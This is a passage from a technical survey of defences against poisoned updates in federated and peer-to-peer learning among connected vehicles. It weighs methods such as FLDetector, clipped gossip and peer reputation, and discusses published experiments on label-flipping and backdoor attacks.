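A trust score is a softer version of the same record. The server might compute

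Tᵢ(t) = β Tᵢ(t−1) + (1 − β) rᵢ(t)

where rᵢ(t) is 1 if participant i passed the filter in round t and 0 if it did not, and then weight each update by Tᵢ. With the probabilities above, the scores settle around 0.9 for honest vehicles and 0.4 for poisoned ones, so a poisoned vehicle keeps nearly half the weight of an honest one. The score meets whichever of the four conditions the underlying filter meets.

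*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) combines a record of this kind with the training loss that each participant reports, which is very easy to collect. After a warm-up, the server gives less weight for several rounds to participants whose loss departs from the usual trend, so an honest car that had one bad round can recover. In the experiment, the malicious participant's deviation spiked sharply once it began to manipulate its reported loss. The paper concludes that loss monitoring is sufficient to detect malicious behaviour, but this is too strong, because a Byzantine car could report a plausible loss alongside a harmful update. A car that trains faithfully on doctored signs would also report a true loss, which may well fall as smoothly as the other cars' losses.

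### Predicting a participant's next update

*FLDetector* (2022) compares each participant with its own past instead of with the other participants. When the shared model changes slightly, an honest participant's gradient should change by a predictable amount, because its data are the same as before. An attacker's invented updates aren't computed from such data, so they may not change in the predicted way.

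1. The server estimates how gradients change as the model moves. It takes the last N changes in the shared model and in the merged gradient, and computes a curvature matrix Ĥ with L-BFGS, a standard approximation that avoids storing the full matrix. All participants share the same Ĥ.
2. It predicts participant i's gradient from the one that the participant sent in the previous round:

 ĝᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + Ĥ (w(t) − w(t−1))

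3. It measures the distance between prediction and reality, and divides by the total over all participants:

 dᵢ(t) = ‖gᵢ(t) − ĝᵢ(t)‖ and d̂ᵢ(t) = dᵢ(t) / Σⱼ dⱼ(t)

4. The suspicion score is the average over the last N rounds:

 sᵢ(t) = (1/N) Σ d̂ᵢ(t−r), where the sum runs over r from 0 to N−1

5. The server tests whether the scores form more than one cluster, using the gap statistic, which compares their clustering with that of evenly scattered points. If they do, it splits them in two with k-means and flags the group with the higher mean score.

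The gap statistic lets the server conclude that nobody is malicious, which LFighter and FLANDRE never do.

For example, if the model has one shared parameter, Ĥ is 2, and that parameter has just fallen by 0.2, the server predicts that every gradient will fall by 0.4.

| Car | Previous gradient | Predicted | Sent | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
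| Snow | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Attacker | −1.0 | −1.4 | −3.0 | 1.6 | 0.91 |

The snow car's gradient is several times larger than the city car's, so most of the earlier filters would flag it as suspicious. It passes here because it is unusual in the same way as last time.

But a car with flipped labels can be just as consistent. In softmax regression, an example's label only adds a fixed term to the gradient, and this term cancels when the server subtracts one round's gradient from the next. If a car sends the full gradient over the same examples each round, its gradient changes between rounds exactly as it would with correct labels. FLDetector therefore can't detect such a car in this model, however many labels are wrong. In deeper networks the cancellation is not exact, but the car is still following the gradient of a fixed dataset. FLDetector is designed to detect manipulated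 updates, so a carmaker worried mainly about doctored signs would gain little from it.

*FLDetector* reports accurate detection of several model-poisoning attacks on three benchmark datasets. In later tests, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector failed in many cases to identify the malicious participants accurately, and attributed this to heterogeneous data. One likely reason is the shared Ĥ, since a mountain car's gradient need not change at the same rate as a city car's. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often mistake honest participants for malicious ones, especially when attackers with different aims are present at once. Both papers propose rival methods, which is an incentive to find fault with existing ones, but the problems they report match those that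 heterogeneous data caused for the single-round filters.

FLDetector needs no anomaly labels or trusted data, and the raw data stay in the cars. As proposed, it does not meet the fourth condition, because the server restarts training after removing the flagged participants. A fleet could carry on from the current model instead, but that model would still contain the poison from earlier rounds. The server also has to store each participant's last update, which again rules out ordinary secure aggregation. With 200-megabyte updates, this takes 20 gigabytes for 100 cars and 2 terabytes for 10,000.

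Comparing participants' models with past ones could in principle work even when most participants are attackers. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, designed a filter called FLANDERS for this situation. It treats the models that participants send in successive rounds as one large time series and looks for values that don't fit the pattern. But if most participants were already attacking when the series began, a forecast based on it would presumably make their behaviour look normal.

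### Checking whether a participant is really training

Progress is another sign of honesty. An attacker who sends random numbers isn't learning anything, which should become obvious over time. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (2021) introduced attestedFL, which checks for progress with three tests.

- The distance between the participant's model and the shared model should shrink as training converges.
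- Successive updates from the same participant should become more alike, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.
- The participant's error on a small validation set at the server should fall over time.

The first two tests meet all four conditions, while the third needs trusted data. The paper's text and pseudocode contradict each other on which side of the thresholds counts as suspicious, so anyone building the system has to decide this for themselves.

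*Defense via Behavior Attestation against Attacks in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Badu-Marfo, Al Mallah and Farooq, 2024) adapted the tests to road traffic. The model predicted speeds on 223 road links in central Toronto from measurements taken every five minutes. The algorithm counts a participant as reliable only if it passes all three tests, but the experiment ran each test separately. In the static attack, one participant always sent random weights. In the pretence attacks, participants trained properly in some rounds and sent false weights in others. The researchers made the ratings themselves.

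| Attack | Distance to shared model | Similarity of successive updates | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | good | strong | weak |
| Pretence | strong | weak | good |
| Pretence by randomly chosen participants | strong | weak | good |

The similarity test detected constant noise early but worked poorly against attackers who alternated between honest and false updates, and the loss kept jumping. The distance test worked in all three cases. Badu-Marfo and colleagues give no detection or false alarm rates and leave open how to choose the threshold, so the ratings only suggest which test to try first.

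They cite mobility as their motive, describing malicious vehicles that move rapidly in and out of a zone, but they simulated five roadside units, which don't move. The simulated attacks were also crude. A car that trains on doctored signs is really training, so its model can approach the shared one and its successive updates can be consistent with one another. It may pass the first two tests, and it could fail the third only if the validation set included the affected signs.

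| Method | No anomaly labels | No trusted data | Raw data stay on board | No full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss trends | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| FLDetector | yes | yes | yes | no, as proposed |
| attestedFL, first two tests | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| attestedFL, third test | yes | no | yes, if the server collects its own set | yes |

### When the honest data change

Concept drift is a change over time in the data or the correct answers that isn't caused by an attack. It can be sudden, as when a speed limit changes, or slow, as when winter approaches. Both kinds break the assumption behind these records that an honest participant will behave much as it has before.

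How FLDetector would react depends on how many cars the change reaches at once. If snow falls on the whole fleet, all the distances dᵢ rise together. Each car's share of the total stays about the same, so no group stands out. If snow reaches only ten cars out of 100, their distances might jump from 0.1 to 1.0 while the other 90 stay at 0.1. Each of the ten would then have ten times the share of any other car, so they would stand out as attackers do.

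Averaging over N rounds reduces this effect. With N = 10 and equal shares before the snow, a jump in one round gives the ten cars a score about 50 per cent above the rest instead of ten times as high. An honest car that changes once therefore has a fair chance of avoiding suspicion, while an attacker who sends inconsistent updates in every round does not. But averaging also protects an attacker who manipulates only one round in ten, and it may not help an honest car that commutes between a snowy valley and a clear city, which could jump every day.

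The first cars to meet a change are affected most, although the fleet needs their data most urgently. A server could hold back their updates until other cars confirm them. If it waits for ten cars to report a new speed limit and 50 pass the sign each day, the delay is a few hours. On a road where only one participating car passes each week, the delay is ten weeks, and the model keeps giving the old limit throughout. Confirmation works well against a handful of hacked or faulty cars, but it doesn't help if somebody has altered the sign, because every car that passes will confirm the false limit.

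Slow poisoning exploits a server that follows drift. If honest data move the best value of a parameter by 0.01 per round as winter approaches, a server that follows this drift must also accept a poisoned group that pushes the parameter by 0.01 per round, unless it has other evidence against the group. After 200 rounds the parameter has moved by 2, although no single step was unusual. Comparison with a fixed reference model would reveal the total change, but honest seasonal drift would produce the same change.

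*FLDetector* tested attackers who attack only periodically and attackers who adapt to the defence, but it did not test honest participants whose data drift. The Toronto study also varied only the attackers' behaviour over time. The false alarm rates in these papers are therefore weak evidence of how often a defence would flag honest members of a fleet when the first week of snow changes their data.

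### Cars that leave, change their names or turn

In *FLDetector*'s experiments, all participants joined every round. In a large fleet, the server is more likely to select each car only occasionally. If it selects 1% of the cars per round, a car needs 500 rounds on average to complete the five in the example above, and training may be over by then. FLDetector's prediction also needs the car's gradient from the previous round. The server could use the last gradient it received from the car, but Ĥ would then have to account for about 100 model updates instead of one, and the car may have replaced its stored images in the meantime.

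Privacy measures make records shorter still. Cars that broadcast safety messages use pseudonyms, temporary identities that they change regularly to avoid being tracked. A record tied to a pseudonym ends when the car changes it, so a poisoned vehicle that changes pseudonyms every two rounds never collects three flags under any one of them. An attacker with several valid pseudonyms can also pose as several cars.

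The server then has to decide how far to trust a newcomer. With β = 0.9 in the trust score, if new names start at 1, a poisoned vehicle that always fails the filter still has a score of 0.81 after two rounds, when it can start again under a new name. If new names start at 0, an honest vehicle that passes nine times out of ten averages only 0.17 after two rounds, so if all honest vehicles change names that often, none of them gains much influence.

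A carmaker's server can avoid most of this by having each car log in under a permanent identity that other road users never see. The system of Badu-Marfo and colleagues also relies on vehicle IDs, but not on precise positions. A permanent login gives up some privacy, because the operator can link all of a car's updates and, with roadside units, tell roughly where the car was when it sent them. Cars that learn directly from unfamiliar cars they pass have no such login, so it is harder for them to maintain reputations for their neighbours.

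A participant may also behave well for a long time and then become malicious, either because an attacker planned it or because someone has just hacked the vehicle. A long good record can then protect the attacker. Suppose the server excludes vehicles flagged in more than 30 per cent of all their rounds. A vehicle that was flagged ten times in 100 honest rounds becomes malicious, and the filter then flags it in 60 per cent of rounds. On average, it takes 67 more rounds to cross the limit. A trust score with β = 0.9 reacts faster. If every update after the change is flagged, the score falls from 1 to below one half in seven rounds. With β = 0.5 it falls to a quarter in two rounds, but a single false alarm then halves an honest vehicle's influence. No setting helps if the attacker needs only a few rounds to plant a backdoor.

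### A certificate against attackers who adapt

The defences described so far were tested in experiments against particular attacks. A certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical bound that holds for every attack of a given kind. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, February 2025) gives a certificate for an attacker who watches a model learn and adjusts the poisoned data during training.

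The learner updates its parameters θ after each data point z by a fixed rule, θ′ = F(θ, z). Each point is poisoned with probability ε and honest otherwise. The attacker knows the learning rule and everything that has happened so far, and can choose any poisoned point from an allowed set, such as all points within a certain distance of the honest mean. It tries to maximize the average of some loss ℓ(θ) over an unlimited time.

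The bound is surprisingly short. For any function V of the parameters,

long-run average of ℓ(θ) ≤ max { E[V(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − V(θ) }

where the maximum covers all possible parameters and all allowed poisoned points. To see why, call the maximum C. Then in every step ℓ(θ) ≤ C + V(θ) − E[V(θ′)]. When one adds this up over many steps, each V cancels with the next one, and only the first and last remain. Divided by the number of steps, they vanish if V stays bounded, which leaves C. Any V gives a valid bound, so the work lies in finding one that makes C small. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions because a computer can then optimise them efficiently.

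A one-parameter example shows what the bound captures. A learner estimates a mean, updating its estimate θ to θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz when it receives a point z. The true mean is 0, honest points have a variance of 1, and one point in 20 is poisoned and lies at most 10 from the mean. Setting V(θ) = aθ² and choosing the best a gives a bound to compare with the effect of an attacker who always sends 10.

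| Learning rate η | Steps to follow half of an honest shift | Squared error under the simple attack | Certified limit for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The slower learner is safer, but it takes ten times as long to follow an honest change. Slowing it further brings little benefit, because the simple attack, which pushes the same way at every opportunity, shifts even the slowest learner by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The squared error therefore never falls below 0.25. Slow learning smooths out bursts of poisoned data, but a steady bias needs a different remedy, such as a tighter limit on how far any point may lie from the rest.

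Bose and colleagues computed certificates for estimating a mean in 20 dimensions and for linear classifiers that separate two classes of images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned. They also applied the method to a linear model that predicts human ratings of a language model's answers. They attacked the image classifiers with flipped labels and with points optimised against the current model. The loss always stayed below the certified limit, as it should. To set the learning rate and the regularisation (a penalty that keeps parameters small), they minimised ordinary loss plus a multiple of the certificate on related tasks. They tuned on digit pairs such as 4 and 9, for instance, before testing on 1 and 7.

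In one result for the mean, learners with carefully shaped random noise in their updates did significantly better than learners without it. This is hard to explain because the noise appears in the published bound only as an extra nonnegative term, so by the paper's own measure it should make the worst case worse.

This setting is very different from cooperative training of a deep network. There is a single learner, with no participants, no aggregation rule and no identities to track. The models are linear, and Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. Computing the certificate for a network with 50 million parameters would require maximising over every setting of them. It also requires knowing the honest distribution or having clean data from similar tasks, which amounts to trusted data. The theorem assumes a fixed honest distribution, so it doesn't cover a fleet whose roads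 and weather change. Finally, a bound on the long-run average allows the model to be very bad for short periods, which are long enough for an accident to happen.

### Moving away from suspect neighbours

*Cost-Aware Distributed Online Learning with Strict Rejection Behavior against Adversarial Agents* (Suo, Chai and colleagues, 2024) considers participants that learn continuously from their neighbours and can't simply cut off a suspect. In a network of vehicles, for instance, the suspect may be relaying messages for others. The paper studies how much effort participants waste by repeatedly absorbing bad information and correcting themselves before they isolate an attacker.

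Participant i has a state xᵢ, a list of numbers that plays the part of a model. It first computes the weighted difference between its neighbours and itself:

δᵢ = Σⱼ ωᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

In ordinary averaging, a participant would add δᵢ to its state. Under strict rejection, the paper's example rule adds δᵢ if its length is at most a threshold θᵢ, and otherwise adds −αδᵢ, with α between 0 and 1. Adding −αδᵢ moves the participant away from information that looks suspicious. The participant then takes its own corrective step towards its target.

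The rule has a weakness if a car uses it unchanged. A car at 1.0 has three honest neighbours at 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 and an attacker sending −6, each with weight 0.2. The difference δ is −1.36. With a threshold of 0.5 and α = 0.5, the car moves to 1.68, further from its honest neighbours than if it had ignored everyone. If the attacker sends −60 instead, the car moves to 7.08. An attacker can therefore push the car any distance by sending a large enough value with the opposite sign, at least until the corrective step pulls the car back. Clipping the difference would limit this. To stay unnoticed, the attacker can send −1.5, which keeps |δ| at 0.46, below the threshold, and the car will move almost half a unit towards the attacker's value in one step.

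Suo and colleagues are concerned with another side effect. A participant that rejects a neighbour moves differently from honest neighbours that never met the attacker, and the mismatch can spread through the network. They counter it with a second, slower layer that adjusts how fast each participant adapts. At intervals, the participant moves its schedule of adaptation rates, γ, part of the way towards a reference schedule:

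γ(new) = (1 − λ) γ(old) + λ γ(reference)

A cap limits the change per period, and the result must stay within a permitted range. If the permitted part of the reference moves by at most D per period and the cap never takes effect, the schedule's error eventually stays below (1 − λ)D/λ. With D = 0.02, this bound is 0.18 for λ = 0.1 and 0.02 for λ = 0.5.

This guarantee covers the schedule but not the accuracy of what the participants learn. The reference can depend on warning signals and on how far neighbours differ from one another, and an attacker may be able to influence both. A high λ then makes the method follow a false reference as quickly as a true one. Suo and colleagues report robust learning with low overhead in simulations, including one of monitoring devices connected by satellite. Their participants follow linear equations and have a known target state, whereas a car that knew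 the best parameters for its model would not need to train. The method needs no anomaly labels, shared raw data or retraining, but for a neural network, knowing the target would amount to having a strong form of trusted data.

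## Learning between vehicles without a server

Cars that exchange models directly can keep training where there is no mobile coverage, and no single company has to run the process. But most of the defences described so far need one computer to receive all the updates of a round, and here none does. Each car has to protect itself using the models a few neighbours send and the data it has recorded.

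### Averaging with the cars in range

As before, car i's new model is wᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, the weighted average of its own trained model and those of the cars in range. The cars can set the weights without a coordinator. With Metropolis weights, a common choice, two neighbouring cars that have dᵢ and dⱼ neighbours give each other the weight

aᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + max(dᵢ, dⱼ))

and each car keeps the remaining weight for its own model. A bad car can lie about dⱼ, but it can never get more than 1/(1 + dᵢ). A car with four neighbours therefore gives each of them at most 0.2, while a car with only one neighbour may give it half.

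He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, point out that the damage here depends on δᵢ, the total weight of car i's bad neighbours, not on the share of bad cars in the whole fleet. A single bad car in contact with everyone can do a lot of harm, especially as it can send each neighbour a different model.

The share of bad cars also varies widely between small neighbourhoods. If one car in ten is bad and each car meets four others at random, a car has a 5.2 per cent chance that at least half of its neighbours are bad. In a fleet of 1,000, that affects about 52 cars in any round. *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping* (2024) proposes that honest participants with mostly malicious neighbours use themselves as the reference, and compare neighbours by their data as well as their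 models. But a car's own data are a small sample too, and Raynal and Troncoso argued that the participants with the most to learn from their neighbours are the least able to judge them.

### Clipping around a car's own model

In self-centred clipping, a car doesn't decide who is honest. It limits how far any neighbour can pull it, using the server's centred clipping with its own model as the centre:

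wᵢ(t+1) = vᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vⱼ − vᵢ) · min(1, τᵢ / ‖vⱼ − vᵢ‖)

Suppose a car at 1.0 has honest neighbours at 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 and a bad one that sends −6, each with weight 0.2. Plain averaging moves the car to −0.36. Clipping the differences at τ = 0.3 leaves −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 unchanged and changes −7 to −0.3, so the car moves to 1.0 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.98. Sending −60 would have the same effect. If the fourth neighbour is instead honest and sends 3.0, the car moves to 1.10, compared with 1.44 under plain averaging, so it still learns from the unusual car, but less.

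A cleverer attacker stays inside the radius, so the victim never clips its model. In what He and colleagues call a dissensus attack, the attacker works out which way the honest neighbours would move the victim's model and sends a model that moves it the other way. In the example, the honest neighbours would move the car by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the attacker sends 0.8, it moves the car by −0.04, and the car stays at 1.0. If the attack continues, the car learns nothing from its neighbours.

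The radius τ is hard to choose. The proof relies on what *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) calls an "oracle" rule, which requires a car to know which neighbours are honest. The same paper describes the radius as a very sensitive parameter and says it is unclear what happens if a car clips too little. In contrast, He et al. report that small changes in the radius made little difference in their experiments. They offer a practical rule based on the distances to a car's closest neighbours, but an attacker can influence such a rule, as the tripled radius in Raynal and Troncoso's tests showed.

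In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024), each participant first filters out some of its neighbours' values, then clips the rest. In the example, this could remove the −6, but it would probably also remove the honest 3.0.

The best evidence for clipping comes from a test that He and colleagues ran with no attackers. They connected two tightly linked groups of participants by a single link. One group had only the digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9. With the geometric median, the trimmed mean or a filter based on local samples, the models in the first group reached only 50 per cent accuracy, because the one participant linked to the other group received a single unfamiliar update among many familiar ones and these rules discarded it. Self-centred clipping did about as well as plain averaging. It also performed best on two better-connected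 networks with nine or ten honest participants and two attackers, where the geometric median came second.

### How the honest cars must be connected

No aggregation rule can help two honest cars learn from each other if every path between them passes through a bad car. He et al. therefore assume that any two honest cars are connected by a path of honest cars. Earlier work on trimmed means made the stronger assumption that the honest cars would stay connected even if some of the links between them were also removed.

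For a good result, the cars need a path between them, and information has to travel along it quickly. The spectral gap γ measures this speed. It is the smallest fraction of the honest cars' disagreement that one round of plain averaging among them can remove. It is 0 for a network in separate pieces and 1 if every car weights all cars equally. For ten cars on a ring road, each in contact with the cars directly ahead and behind, γ is 0.13 and the disagreement halves in about five rounds. For 100 cars on the same road, γ is 0.0013 and halving takes over 500 rounds.

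With attackers, one round of clipping with a suitable radius multiplies the disagreement by at most

1 − γ + c √δ_max

where δ_max is the largest δᵢ of any honest car and c is a constant. If γ is smaller than c√δ_max, the factor exceeds 1 and the theorem promises nothing. For training, the condition is that δ_max is at most of the order of γ². The average squared gradient then falls to the order of

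δ_max ζ² / γ²

and ζ² measures how much the honest cars' gradients differ, as G² did earlier. The factor 1/γ² is about 60 for the ten cars on the ring road and about 580,000 for the hundred.

Part of this weakness is unavoidable. Suppose the only link between the cars of two towns is a pair of commuters, one honest and one bad, and every car in town A holds the value 0. In one case, town B also holds 0, and the bad commuter tells A about an invented town where every car holds 1. In the other case, town B holds 1, and the bad commuter invents a town that holds 0. Town A hears of one town at 0 and one at 1 either way, so it can't tell the two cases apart. The true average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so whatever value A settles on is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. The attacker needs only one car to cause this error, however large the towns are.

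Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025) give a sharper limit in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, based on the algebraic connectivity μ of the honest network. This is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, and it is larger for networks that are harder to cut apart. If honest cars can have bad neighbours with a total weight of b, an algorithm can be robust on every network with a given μ only if 2b < μ. Their practical rule needs 4b < μ.

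If every link has weight 1 and 20 honest cars are all in contact, μ is 20, so the limit is nine bad cars and the practical rule is safe with four. For ten honest cars in a ring, μ is 0.38, and the guarantee doesn't cover even one bad neighbour. Some networks may tolerate more bad cars than the general limit. He and colleagues recommend adding random links. In their two-group test, one extra link raised γ from 0.015 to 0.029 and sped up learning with clipping. Cars could add such links by occasionally exchanging models with a distant car over the mobile network, where there is coverage.

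### Opinion dynamics

A car can also protect itself by being stubborn. Ballotta, Bastianello and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized and Resilient Distributed Learning Through Opinion Dynamics*, borrow a model from sociology in which people listen to their neighbours but never quite give up their original opinion. Each participant trains two models and mixes them:

yᵢ(t+1) = yᵢ(t) − α∇Lᵢ(yᵢ(t))

zᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ zⱼ(t) − α∇Lᵢ(zᵢ(t))

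xᵢ(t+1) = λ yᵢ(t+1) + (1 − λ) zᵢ(t+1)

The first model, y, learns only from the participant's own data, so neighbours cannot affect it. The second, z, learns by ordinary averaging. The participant uses the third, x, and λ sets how independent x is of the neighbours, from 0 (full cooperation) to 1 (isolation). A car that stores all three versions of a 200-megabyte model needs 600 megabytes. A second version of the algorithm needs two thirds as much storage, but its accuracy across all participants' data was lower in the main test.

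If the false part of the bad participants' messages has a length of at most E in each round, the result ends up within

(1 − λ) E / (1 − ζ)

of what it would have been without an attack, where ζ < 1 now stands for the factor by which the remaining error shrinks per round. A higher λ therefore reduces the damage, but it also moves the attack-free result itself towards what the participant could have learned alone.

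The limit E matters a great deal because z has no other protection. In the earlier example, one round of averaging gives z = −0.36. With y = 1.0 and λ = 0.5, the car ends up at 0.32. If the attacker sends −60 instead, z is −11.16 and the car ends up at −5.08. Ballotta and colleagues reply that participants could easily detect and exclude anyone who sends such extreme values. This is reasonable, but the car then also needs a filter or a clipping rule.

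Tests of the method used MNIST with 100 participants, ten of whom added random noise to the models they sent. When each participant lacked five of the ten digits, λ = 0.25 was clearly better than both plain averaging and training alone, while 0.5 and 0.75 were only slightly better than training alone. Without attackers, plain averaging was the most accurate. The attack was fairly mild because random noise partly cancels out over time, unlike a steady push in one direction. Some participants did worse with longer training, so they had to stop early.

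All the classifiers were simple, with a single best solution. For deep networks, the mixing step could itself cause problems. In one of He and colleagues' tests, two groups each had models with over 80 per cent accuracy, but the average of all the models scored below 30 per cent because the groups had converged to different solutions. Mixing y and z could reduce accuracy in the same way.

### Peer reputation and coalitions

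The defence that Bouhaddi and Adi presented in *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) has each participant keep a private score for every neighbour. In each round, participant i takes the coordinate-wise median of its neighbours' models and measures each neighbour's distance dᵢⱼ from it. It then updates the reputation rᵢⱼ, which starts at 1:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ / √(Var + ε))

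rᵢⱼ(t+1) = 0.7 rᵢⱼ(t) + 0.3 sᵢⱼ

Var is the variance of the distances, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weights in the next average are proportional to the reputations.

A single extreme neighbour increases the spread, which is a drawback of dividing by it. With four neighbours, that neighbour's score can't fall much below 0.1, however extreme the value it sends. Suppose the car in the example gives itself a fixed reputation of 1. Once the reputations have settled, an attacker who keeps sending −6 moves the average to 0.88, which is tolerable, but one who keeps sending −60 moves it to −0.43. Clipping would prevent extreme values from moving the average this far.

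Attackers who send similar models create a different problem, since they look consistent and earn good reputations. A participant therefore suspects a coalition if three things are true at once:

- the variance is very low (below 0.001)
- more than 60 per cent of its neighbours have a reputation of at least 0.8
- its loss on its own data is still high (above 0.5)

It then enters a self-healing phase, in which it gives its own model a weight of 0.95 for ten rounds. If its loss has fallen by then, it gradually gives its neighbours' models more weight again.

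Bouhaddi and Adi simulated 50 participants with uneven MNIST data and about four neighbours each. Reputation alone detected over 65 per cent of malicious neighbours when there was one attacker, 42 per cent when two fifths of the neighbours colluded and 18 per cent when all of them did. The full defence detected over 90 per cent in every case. They give no false alarm rates, which matter because a participant that distrusts everyone would score 100 per cent when every neighbour is malicious.

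Honest neighbours could easily trigger the coalition test. If a car drives into its first snow among cars that have all trained in dry weather, their models agree, their reputations are good and its own loss is high. It would then stop accepting its neighbours' models for ten rounds. Conversely, the test would miss a backdoor that doesn't affect the model's output on ordinary inputs, because the loss wouldn't rise.

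### Flipped labels in a simulated fleet

In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (May 2025), Demir, Jafari and colleagues measured how poisoning affects moving vehicles that combine their models by simple averaging. They used VeReMi Extension, a public dataset of simulated traffic, with 100 vehicles. Of these, 94 had data, between 86 and 2,514 training messages each. Each vehicle used 22 features per message to learn to tell ordinary safety messages from those of an attacker flooding the network. The links between vehicles changed as they moved.

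Vehicles that trained alone reached an average accuracy of 68.1 per cent, and the worst of them reached 47.2 per cent. With cooperation, the average rose to 80.0 per cent and the worst vehicle reached 70.4 per cent. A vehicle's accuracy with cooperation correlated more strongly with the average size of its connected group (0.58) than with how much data it had (0.44).

Demir and colleagues then flipped labels at 25, 47 or 70 vehicles. They first chose the vehicles that had been most accurate when training alone, which an attacker would be unlikely to know. They also tried choosing vehicles based on their contacts with other vehicles, which an attacker could observe by radio. The table gives average accuracy when the chosen vehicles had all their labels flipped.

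| Vehicles chosen by | 25 poisoned | 47 poisoned | 70 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when training alone | 73.8% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Number of neighbours | 72.0% | 64.1% | 53.6% |
| Size of connected group | 70.1% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Share of time in contact | 73.2% | 64.3% | 54.0% |

The attacker therefore needs no inside knowledge. Poisoning alone reduced accuracy to 53.1 per cent at worst, close to guessing between two classes, and the worst vehicle scored 31.5 per cent. This required poisoning 70 of the 94 vehicles with data, more than any defence based on an honest majority could handle. With a quarter of the labels flipped on the same 70 vehicles, accuracy was still 75.4 per cent. Compared with the 68.1 per cent for training alone, an honest vehicle still did better on average by cooperating when 25 vehicles were poisoned, but would probably have done better alone when 47 were.

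According to Demir and colleagues, the damage spreads over several hops. To see how the averaging formula causes this, suppose a poisoned car at the end of a line keeps sending −1, while the others start at 0 and give each neighbour a third of the weight. The next car is at −0.33 after one round, the car behind it at −0.11 after two, and the third at −0.04 after three. The published accuracies are for the whole fleet, not broken down by distance from the poisoned cars, so the experiment doesn't show how far the damage spread in practice.

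Radio jamming can add to the damage from poisoning by cutting vehicles off from their neighbours. With 47 vehicles poisoned and 47 jammed, accuracy fell to 47.2 per cent. But combining the attacks sometimes helped the fleet, because jamming can also isolate vehicles with bad models. Demir and colleagues did not test any defences.

### Targeted flips and a trigger made of coordinates

The October 2025 follow-up, *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, uses the same vehicles and messages, but the attacker mislabels only malicious messages so that they pass as benign. A vehicle that trained alone missed 23 per cent of malicious messages without an attack, 54 per cent when the attacker had flipped half of the malicious labels, and all of them when it had flipped every one. In the cooperating fleet, the attacker chose vehicles by the size of their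 connected group and flipped all their malicious labels. The fleet then missed 56 per cent of malicious messages with 25 poisoned vehicles and 84 per cent with 70.

For the backdoor, the attacker sets the two position features of some malicious training messages to (0, 0) and labels them benign. After the attacker altered 3 per cent of its data, a vehicle training alone let through 83 per cent of malicious messages with this trigger, but missed hardly more ordinary malicious messages than before. Cooperation weakened the attack considerably. With ten vehicles poisoned, the success rate across the fleet was just over 20 per cent, and the attacker had to poison 70 vehicles to reach 90 per cent. Ten vehicles is a large number for an attacker to compromise, but a 20 per cent success rate would be far too high for a safety function.

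The paper proposes a filter for each attack, and both work on the data inside each vehicle. Against flipped labels, the vehicle compresses its messages to two dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means. It treats a message labelled benign as poisoned if the message lies closer to the malicious cluster, and either removes it or corrects its label. The version used for the main results relies on the labels from before the attack, which a real vehicle wouldn't have. It caught 78 per cent of poisoned messages but also flagged 27 per cent of benign ones. Without those labels, the filter raised more false alarms for the same number of poisoned messages caught. Across the fleet, the filter improved the detection of malicious messages by 23 per cent on average.

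Against the backdoor, the vehicle measures how far each position is from the median position:

index = |x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The filter removes every message with an index above 2. If positions followed a bell curve, this would discard about 5 per cent of clean messages per coordinate. The filter took about half a second for the whole dataset and improved the detection of malicious messages by 38.8 per cent on average. It works because the trigger position, (0, 0), is unusual. It could miss a trigger near the middle of town, which would have a low index, and discard honest messages from the outskirts, which would have a high one.

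The paper's reason for testing the defences on vehicles with many neighbours is doubtful. The paper says this choice of vehicles gave the strongest attack, but two rows in its results table seem to have swapped columns, since their probabilities don't add up to one. With the columns swapped back, choosing vehicles by group size is slightly more damaging.

### When links appear and vanish

A car's neighbours change as it moves, so it can't count on having a good set. If each set has a 5.2 per cent chance of being at least half bad, a car that meets 20 independent sets has a 66 per cent chance of meeting at least one like that. Clipping limits the damage from a single bad meeting. Reputation hardly helps, because it needs repeated meetings. With Bouhaddi and Adi's settings, the attacker who sends −6 still has a reputation of 0.73 after one exchange and 0.54 after two. On a motorway the cars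 may never meet again, and even if they did, a change of pseudonym would erase the attacker's record.

The cars within range of a vehicle aren't a random sample either. Cars driving in the same direction stay in range of each other much longer, and they have often passed the same signs. If one of those signs was doctored, most of a car's neighbours may have learned the same error.

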